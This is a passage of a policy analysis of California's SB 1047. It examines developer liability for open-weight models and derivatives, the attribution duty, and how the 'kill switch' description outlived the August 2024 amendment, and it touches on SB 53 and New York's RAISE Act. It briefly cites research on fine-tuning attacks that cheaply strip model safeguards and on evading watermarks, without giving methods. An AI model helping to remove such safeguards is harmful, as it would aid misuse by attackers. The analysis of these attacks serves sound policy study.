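(3 × 10^25) ÷ 10^26 = 30% of the original training compute

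Dolphin's share of 0.03 per cent was a thousandth of that. In *Deep Ignorance*, the attacks used 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train the models. Even the most durable safeguard in these studies has therefore been tested against only a tiny fraction of the retraining for which Larch would have remained responsible under the bill.

Calvin presented the $10 million minimum as protection for the open-source community, because anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer. It would have protected people who adapt models, but a higher minimum would have left publishers responsible for more of what other people did with their models. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost only about $1,250, so the minimum would not have relieved a publisher of responsibility for the most obvious form of misuse.

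The final text required developers to take reasonable care in testing and prevention. Brooks overstated this when he said they would have to guarantee their models against $10 million of modification by sophisticated attackers, but he was right that they would have had to consider well-funded attackers. Larch could not have tried every modification within that budget, since each might cost up to a tenth as much as a $100 million training run. It would have needed to choose a few plausible attacks and explain why testing those was enough.

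Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative excluded cheaply fine-tuned copies. This drafting error might have given Larch another defence, but it would probably have made little difference, because Larch's tests would still have had to cover post-training modifications of any size, and Larch could not have released the original model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk.

### Tracing harm back to a model

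Brooks also objected to the attribution duty. He wrote that it demanded surveillance incompatible with open release, and compared a developer to a paper company that had to monitor what its customers printed.

The final text required a developer to take reasonable care that the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any critical harm that followed, could be attributed "to them", meaning to the models. The comparison assumes a broader duty, under which Larch would have to know who was using its model and for what. If a criminal used a copy of Larch's model to write an attack program, this provision would have required Larch to take reasonable care that the program could be traced to the model, but not to the criminal.

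Larch could have trained the model to leave a watermark, a hidden pattern in its output that a detector can recognise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that watermarks and similar records can link generated content to its source, but that capable attackers can often get round them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing harmful models and their actions as a research priority. No publisher could therefore have promised reliable attribution in 2024.

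The bill did not require such a promise, because developers had to take only reasonable care, and only to the extent reasonably possible. Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, contrasted this with AB 3211, another California bill of that year, which he said called for 99 per cent reliable watermarks. If no good method existed for open weights, Larch could have documented what it had tried and still released the model. A hosted provider's logs would have made attribution easier, but the attribution duty alone would probably not have stopped anyone from publishing.

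### Responsibility for what other people do

The strongest objection concerned liability for misuse. In the letter of 7 August 2024 published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Lofgren wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable if someone else misused its model. She predicted that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." She pointed out that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had just recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. She cited Meta's decision not to release its latest multimodal models in the European Union as evidence that companies do withhold products.

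Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open AI, wrote to Senator Wiener the next day. They supported the bill's aims and its plan for a public computing cluster, but wanted responsibility to depend on who could prevent a harm. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot give reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They were especially worried about the requirement to identify tests that would give such assurance for derivative models. They also found the term "reasonable assurance" too vague, and asked for a broader definition of open-source AI that included models released with some restrictions.

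Both letters were about the July text, and amendments later that month addressed some of their concerns. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which is based on what a sensible person would have done in the circumstances. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but legally more predictable, because courts have used the standard for centuries. Legislators also dropped the definition of open-source AI instead of broadening it. The organisations' main request was not met, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives.

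The final text listed four factors for a court to consider, without making any of them decisive:

1. The quality of the developer's safety plan.
2. Whether the developer had followed it.
3. How the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.
4. How rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

A careful publisher could do well on the first two and the fourth. The comparison with other developers would be harder, because most companies with models of that size offer only hosted access. Their plans can include monitoring and emergency corrections, which might make Larch's plan look inferior even if Larch had done everything possible for an open release. The list did not require a court to compare open models only with each other.

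The final text also narrowed which harms counted. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and it counted other harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled" it. Calvin explained the second limit with the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. The original developer would not be responsible if the criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

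This answers the ransom note comparison, because a word processor adds little to a criminal's ability to write one, and the harm would be far below the bill's threshold anyway. Publishers would still have had some responsibility for what strangers did with their models, because the bill expressly listed release as one way a developer could enable harm. If Larch's model gave a small group the practical help it needed to make a biological weapon, Larch would not have had a complete defence just because others had downloaded and modified the model.

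Defenders pointed out that existing law already let people sue a company for negligence if its carelessness caused harm. Brookings therefore argued that the bill affected open release only where existing law did not impose a similar standard. Mowshowitz added that a developer who could not release a dangerous model with reasonable care should not release it, with or without SB 1047.

That reply is partly right, but the bill would still have added some burden. Courts had rarely applied negligence law to a model that a stranger had modified and used for a crime, and a publisher could have argued that only the stranger was to blame. SB 1047 would have weakened that argument by explicitly naming derivatives and release. It would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan and audit reports, which plaintiffs could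 later have used against them.

Lofgren also objected that no standard tests yet existed for a developer to confirm that a model might cause critical harm. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener pointed to draft federal guidance and to the testing commitments that large developers had already made. He warned that legislators who waited for complete standards would never act. He summarized the duties as testing for catastrophic abilities and taking reasonable steps to reduce them, but he did not directly answer her prediction about downstream liability. Her doubts about testing still applied to open models in 2026, when Hossain and colleagues found no standard way to measure resistance to tampering, so they built one.

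### Which open models the duties would have affected

The bill's duties applied only to models above the coverage thresholds, so they would not have directly affected Llama 3.1 405B or gpt-oss. The publisher of a covered model would have had to test it, write and publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance. Mowshowitz cited a small prediction market that gave an 81 per cent chance of an audit costing less than $500,000. That amount is 0.5 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run, though a publisher might have had to keep paying for years. The publisher would have had to file statements for as long as the model remained in public use and, unlike a hosted provider, could not have ended that use by withdrawing the model.

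These costs would have been the main burden for a covered model that stayed below the danger level even after expert modification, and they would hardly have deterred a company that could afford the training. If a covered model instead gave substantial help with critical harm once somebody had removed its safeguards, a hosted provider might have managed the risk with monitoring and account checks, but Larch would have had to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private. Brookings accepted that the bill could make open release harder in this situation. Mowshowitz agreed but said this would happen "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous".

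GLM-5.3 shows what such a model might look like. Vonk reported that in Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. A developer subject to SB 1047 would have struggled to defend publishing the weights of a covered model with similar abilities and easily removable safeguards.

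A developer would have had a better defence if another open model could already do the same things, because its own release would then have enabled little that was new. The duties would therefore have weighed most heavily on the first company to publish a covered model with a dangerous new ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in cyber, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Being behind the best hosted models would not have been much of an excuse. A hosted provider can refuse a criminal's requests, so an equally capable hosted model does not make an open one harmless.

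The chilling effect Lofgren feared is most plausible where tests are inconclusive. O'Brien and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons, while OpenAI treated one of its products as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Both companies kept the weights private and added protections. Under SB 1047, a company with similar results for a covered model could have published the weights only if it was prepared to argue later that the remaining risk had been reasonable. Some companies would probably have offered hosted access instead, even for models that would have turned out to be safe.

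## Why the "kill switch" claim continued after the text changed

An amendment on 22 August 2024 limited SB 1047's shutdown requirement to the models and copies that developers controlled. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill five weeks later, several news outlets still reported that it required a "kill switch" and left out that limit. After the amendment, the claim continued mostly in this loose form. The stronger claim, that the shutdown requirement would end open-weight releases, was made mainly before the amendment, although some later articles repeated it.

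### What people said and which text they were describing

In early June 2024, the Financial Times reported on Silicon Valley's backlash against the bill, in an article that Ars Technica also carried. Slashdot's 7 June summary, *California AI Bill Sparks Backlash from Silicon Valley Giants* (2024), said that developers would have to create a "kill switch" for their models and that legislators were considering amendments on open-source AI. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that Wiener had promised not to apply the shutdown requirement to open-sourced models. Neither Slashdot nor Bloomberg Law mentioned that the 5 June text already had an exception for models released under standard public licences.

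In July, Foley & Lardner listed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" among developers' duties but did not define "full shutdown". In *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, Amélie Lacourt (2024) of the European Audiovisual Observatory also used the nickname "kill switch" but gave the whole definition, including the words "controlled by a developer".

Critics made their strongest statements in the first half of August. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the requirement applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. On August 6, Li wrote that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". On August 13, GZERO Media repeated Y Combinator's June warning of a "de facto ban" without mentioning that the requirement covered only copies a developer controlled.

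Brooks is the clearest example of a critic who took account of the changes. By 23 August, he was attributing the shutdown problem to "earlier drafts". His readers could have concluded that legislators had dropped the requirement altogether, but it still applied to copies that developers controlled. Three days later, Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, described full shutdown to Fortune's readers as a way to pull the plug, again without mentioning any limit.

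Reporters covering the veto described the shutdown clause differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that companies would have needed to be able to turn off models they "directly control". Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024), an NPR story, mentioned only a "kill switch" in case systems "were misused or went rogue". TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill* described a full shutdown of "any AI model". This was wrong because most models fell below the bill's thresholds and the duty covered only the developer's own copies. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) used the term "kill switch" and stated in the same paragraph that the duty was limited to copies the developer controlled.

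In the table, "incomplete" means that the writer described a shutdown requirement without its limit but drew no false conclusion about open models.

| Date | Source | Statement about shutdown | Wording in force | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | Financial Times, as summarised by Slashdot | Developers must create a "kill switch" | Early June | Incomplete |
| 7 June | Bloomberg Law | Wiener promises to exclude open-sourced models | Early June | Correct, but the text already had an exception |
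| July | Foley & Lardner | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | Late June | Incomplete |
| July | Lacourt | Gives the full definition | Late June | Correct |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Applies to all covered models, whoever controls them | Late June | Arguable |
| 6 August | Li | Will devastate open source; developers will fear deletion of downloads | Late June | Arguable on scope, wrong on deletion |
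| 13 August | GZERO Media | Repeats the "de facto ban" warning | Late June | Arguable |
| 23 August | Brooks | Places the problem in "earlier drafts" | August | Correct for open models, though the duty remained |
| 26 August | Brice | A way to pull the plug | August | Incomplete |
| 11 September | Kohler | Covers models "controlled by the developer" | August | Correct |
| 29 September | Michigan Public | Companies must enable a "kill switch" | August | Incomplete |
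| 29 September | Los Angeles Times | Covers models that companies "directly control" | August | Correct |
| 29–30 September | TheWrap | Full shutdown of "any AI model" | August | Wrong |
| 30 September | Gibson Dunn | Covers models and derivatives "in their control" | August | Correct |
| 2025 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | SB 1047 required "shutdown capabilities" | August | Incomplete |

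Andreessen Horowitz, Li and Y Combinator argued that the requirement applied to open models, and the late June wording gave all three some support. None of the writers in the later rows made that argument anew. The rows are a selection, so they can't establish how common each kind of statement was. The incomplete descriptions among them came from news outlets, a law firm and a legislative committee, not from the bill's declared opponents.

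### Two months of unclear wording

The late June definition explains the August statements well. Andreessen Horowitz relied on it. A Brookings article accused the bill's opponents of several misrepresentations but called Li's claim "more ambiguous" because of the definition. The unclear wording stayed in the bill from 20 June until at least 19 August, while investors, academics and members of Congress were writing their letters.

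It also weakened Wiener's 1 July assurance that the limit was "crystal clear". Anyone who then looked up the definition had some reason to doubt his other assurances.

Legislators fixed the wording 38 days before the veto, which gave reporters enough time to learn about it. But the fix was part of a large package of amendments, and other changes in it mattered more to most readers. Brookings described the new limits on when the attorney general could sue as the most significant amendment. A reporter could have followed the August news fairly closely and still missed the change to the shutdown definition.

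### Summaries that left out the definition

California bills open with an official digest written by the Legislature's lawyers. The digest in the final version of SB 1047 states that developers must implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown, as defined". The definition, which covers only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", appears seven pages later. The digest omits this limit from its summary of the shutdown requirement, although its summary of the incident-reporting duty includes the phrase "controlled by the developer".

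CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state bills, reproduces the digest on its page for SB 1047. TheWrap's error probably also came from the digest. Its article quotes the phrase "implementing the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which matches the digest word for word, while the operative clause begins with "Implement". The quotation stops just before "as defined", and TheWrap then adds its own ending, "of any AI model". Someone who reads only the digest can easily make that mistake.

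Like the digest, Foley & Lardner's July summary limits incident reports to derivatives "within the control of the developer" but gives no limit for shutdown, although the bill's definition at the time contained one for derivatives. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community that the shutdown requirement would not affect downloaded models. A year later, in an analysis of Wiener's next AI bill, the committee left out that limit and wrote only that SB 1047 would have required developers to "implement shutdown capabilities". It was summarising a long bill in one sentence and had no reason to make it sound harsher than it was. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill similarly lists "the ability to shut down the model" as a safeguard.

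Lack of space only partly excuses leaving out the limit on the shutdown requirement, since the Los Angeles Times included it in three words, "they directly control". But the newspaper also applied the limit to liability, reporting that the attorney general could hold developers liable for harm from models they directly controlled. The final text did not limit liability that way. Because some of its duties covered only the developer's copies and others covered every copy, even a careful reporter could attach the limit to the wrong one.

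This explanation has the most direct support, because TheWrap's quotation matches the digest. It explains incomplete descriptions much better than it explains the claim of a ban. A reader who learned from NPR that the bill required a "kill switch" would still have had to work out, or hear elsewhere, that nobody can switch off a downloaded model.

### Old arguments in new articles

Many people got that second step from Li's article. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted it a day later in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, and the German technology site heise online reported her objection to the kill switch to readers in Europe in *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* reports that the members of Congress who wrote against the bill cited Li's article prominently, as did Nancy Pelosi, the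 former Speaker of the House. Pelosi described Li as California's top AI academic.

All of this happened while the late June wording was still current, so nobody in the chain was ignoring the August text. The difficulty came afterwards, because the earlier articles still described the old wording. On 11 September, for example, Kohler stated the limit correctly in his list of the bill's requirements. Further down, he reported Li's warning that developers would avoid models that somebody could render inoperative, but did not add that legislators had since amended the definition. A reader could finish the article with both the correct rule and an objection to the old one. Fortune still had Li's article on its site in February 2026, with no note about the amendment. Opinion pages rarely add such notes, and Li had been writing about the bill as it stood at the time.

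News outlets reused short quotations in the same way. On 27 August, Fortune reproduced a 12 July post in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI". The post predated the August amendments. It did not mention shutdown, but a reader who had heard about the kill switch could easily have assumed that LeCun was referring to it.

GZERO Media's article of 13 August may have reused some background from earlier reporting, as well as Y Combinator's letter. It says the California Senate passed the bill "last month", but the vote was on 21 May, so the phrase would have been correct in June.

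Organisations also referred back to their own earlier statements. Shortly before the governor's decision, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wrote that it had raised concerns in May "and those concerns remain". It cited the burden on open-source development but did not specify which parts of its May criticism the amendments had addressed.

### Ten sets of amendments

By the dates in LegiScan and on the title page of the California Legislature's 5 June text, the ten amended versions appeared over 155 days, with an average of

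155 ÷ 9 ≈ 17 days

between one version and the next. Even well-informed people fell behind. Bloomberg Law described the protection for open-source developers as a promise two days after a version of it had appeared in print, and Brooks counted nine rounds of amendments the day after the tenth.

However, the definition of full shutdown changed only three times across the bill's many versions, and the original wording stood for almost four months, from 7 February to 5 June, before the first change. Checking the definition before publishing would have taken a few minutes. The frequent amendments made it easier to be out of date by accident, but they don't explain why so few writers checked one of the bill's best-known clauses.

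### A nickname that was still accurate

"Kill switch" was still a fair informal name for the shutdown requirement after the August amendment, because a developer that turns off its own copies of a hosted model stops it for all users. Journalists therefore had no reason to drop the phrase. But it also suggests a device that disables a program wherever it runs, and readers could still take it that way.

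Gibson Dunn and Lacourt used the nickname accurately by adding a few words about control. Other writers omitted that limit without using the nickname. TheWrap wrote of a "full shutdown", and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* called the requirement an "emergency stop" that would shut the model down completely. So the nickname probably helped people remember the idea and misunderstand its scope, but the missing definition caused more of the misunderstanding.

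### Objections that the amendment did not answer

The new shutdown definition did not change developers' responsibility for what others did with their models, which had always been a second reason many opponents expected the bill to harm open models. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that he was glad legislators were exploring ways to make the bill less bad, but he still thought it regulated hypothetical risks. KQED reported that critics like him thought the mere threat of a lawsuit from the attorney general would discourage large companies from sharing open-source software.

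After the August amendments, opponents' formal letters relied on this second reason. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight organisations urged Newsom to veto the bill. They acknowledged that its supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In September, 228 people, many of them founders, engineers and academics, signed an *Open Letter* warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". Neither letter mentioned the shutdown requirement. More than a dozen signatories of the *Open Letter* added messages about open models, and none of these blamed a kill switch. In one, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia predicted that the bill would make it "far too risky" for large companies to publish weights.

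This is good evidence that organised opponents adjusted. They dropped the shutdown argument, or at least stopped leading with it, but kept the conclusion that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI. That was the headline message in both July and September, so the public would hardly have noticed the change. If the kill switch was the best-known reason for that message, hearing the message again would have made the reason seem still valid.

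### Interests and distrust

Both sides pointed to their opponents' motives. Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its August letter that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and was a leading investor in open-source developers. According to The Deep View, Li had founded a start-up that reached a $1 billion valuation within months, with money from the same firm. Fortune reported that the start-up had raised $230 million. Lovely complained that Fortune had not mentioned Li's connection to the firm when it published her article, and that the members of Congress who cited the article had not mentioned it either.

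Readers deserved to know about the advocates' financial interest, but it has no bearing on whether the argument was correct, and it doesn't explain well why the claim continued after August. If financial interest had kept the claim alive, the advocates with the most at stake should have kept making it. The coalition letter and the September letter, whose signatories included partners at Andreessen Horowitz, left it out. NPR and the Assembly committee, which had nothing to gain from a misunderstanding, published the incomplete version. Money may help explain how the argument reached so many people in the summer, but it doesn't explain why the argument survived in that form.

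Distrust better explains why Wiener's denials persuaded so few opponents. Chris Lengerich, the founder of a start-up group called Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that he and others had worked with the senator's office early on. They decided to campaign publicly because they felt the office was not taking "the magnitude of the concerns" seriously. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz answered Wiener's assurances one by one, and replied "that's just not true" to his statement that the bill protected open source. Wiener had accused the firm of inflammatory statements, and he told Fortune that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". People in such a dispute have little reason to accept their opponent's account of what his bill means. They would more readily believe a clear definition, which they did not have until late August.

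### What experiments on corrected claims add

Psychologists have found that information can keep shaping what people think after it has been corrected, which they call the continued influence effect. In a well-known experiment, Johnson and Seifert (*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, 1994) had volunteers read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, the volunteers read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Some later read a correction that the closet had been empty. The researchers then asked questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

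Most of the volunteers who had read the correction could recall it, but many still referred to the paint and gas in their answers. They seem to have needed some explanation for the fire, and the correction took one away without replacing it. When the researchers added evidence of another cause, arson, in a further experiment, volunteers relied on the discredited information much less.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of this kind, with more than 6,500 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections greatly reduced the influence of false information but did not eliminate it. They worked less well when people had encountered the information several times or when it came from a credible source, and better when the original source made the correction.

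Some of this fits SB 1047. People heard about the kill switch repeatedly, and one of the world's best-known AI researchers vouched for the danger. The denial that it applied to downloaded models also left open what the switch was for. A fuller correction would have explained that the switch was for the developer's own training runs and servers, much as the arson evidence gave the volunteers another cause for the fire. Wiener did mention the limit to a developer's own models in his replies, but he mostly described what the bill would not do.

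The comparison has serious limits, though. The volunteers all read the correction, while many people who followed SB 1047 probably never saw the August definition, so they could be wrong without misremembering anything. The experiment also involved a plain factual error about the contents of a closet, whereas the claim about SB 1047 was arguable when its best-known advocates made it, and legislators amended the bill afterward. Reporters could also check the text while they wrote, which the volunteers could not. The research makes it plausible that some readers kept the old belief after learning of the amendment, but it does little to explain why professional writers left out the limit. The digest and the reuse of old material are better explanations for that.

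### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention shutdown, a kill switch, open-source AI or model weights. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation only in general terms.

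The claim was therefore not one of Newsom's stated reasons, though a veto message may not include everything that persuaded a governor. Gibson Dunn noted that on 17 September he had voiced concern about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. Fortune reported on the day of the veto that he also wanted Li to lead a group that would work on future AI rules. He may well have believed that the bill would harm open models. But liability could have caused the chilling effect as easily as a shutdown requirement, and nothing in his message indicates that he thought the requirement applied to downloaded copies.

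Newsom's veto message also didn't describe the shutdown clause. It summarized the bill's duties as "certain safeguards and policies", so reporters who wanted to explain what he had rejected had to find a description elsewhere, and the official digest was the obvious place to look.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the return of the phrase

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A proposed requirement to disclose whether they had that ability had also been removed from the bill by the hearing of 11 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the plans that a large developer would have to publish. The closest to a shutdown provision was a description of how the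 developer identified and responded to critical safety incidents, which could include a shutdown but didn't have to.

SB 53 applies to open-weight models. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing the weights. A developer that publishes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must issue a transparency report with it. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must follow its own published safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires the developer to control copies that others hold. The drafters also limited the section on protecting weights from theft to "unreleased model weights", so a developer does not have to explain how it will secure weights it has already published.

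According to the committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes. The first two groups had signed the August 2024 coalition letter. The committee listed about a dozen concessions to opponents, on matters such as audits, penalties, revenue thresholds and whistleblowers, but none concerned a kill switch. SB 53 had no shutdown requirement on which opponents could base the old argument, although they still disliked the regulation.

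New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also had no shutdown requirement. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to write safety protocols and report serious incidents, and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition raised the same difficulty for open-weight models as the release rule in SB 1047. When the bill passed, the technology news site TechCrunch noted that it did not require a "kill switch", so reporters were still using the phrase to explain new AI safety bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

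In 2026, the phrase reappeared in the title of Representative Ted Lieu's federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Opponents had used it against SB 1047, but Lieu, a supporter of regulation, expected it to appeal to voters. His bill limits the shutdown duty to large companies that operate a model and offer access to it, but a headline that gives only the bill's name will omit that limit too.
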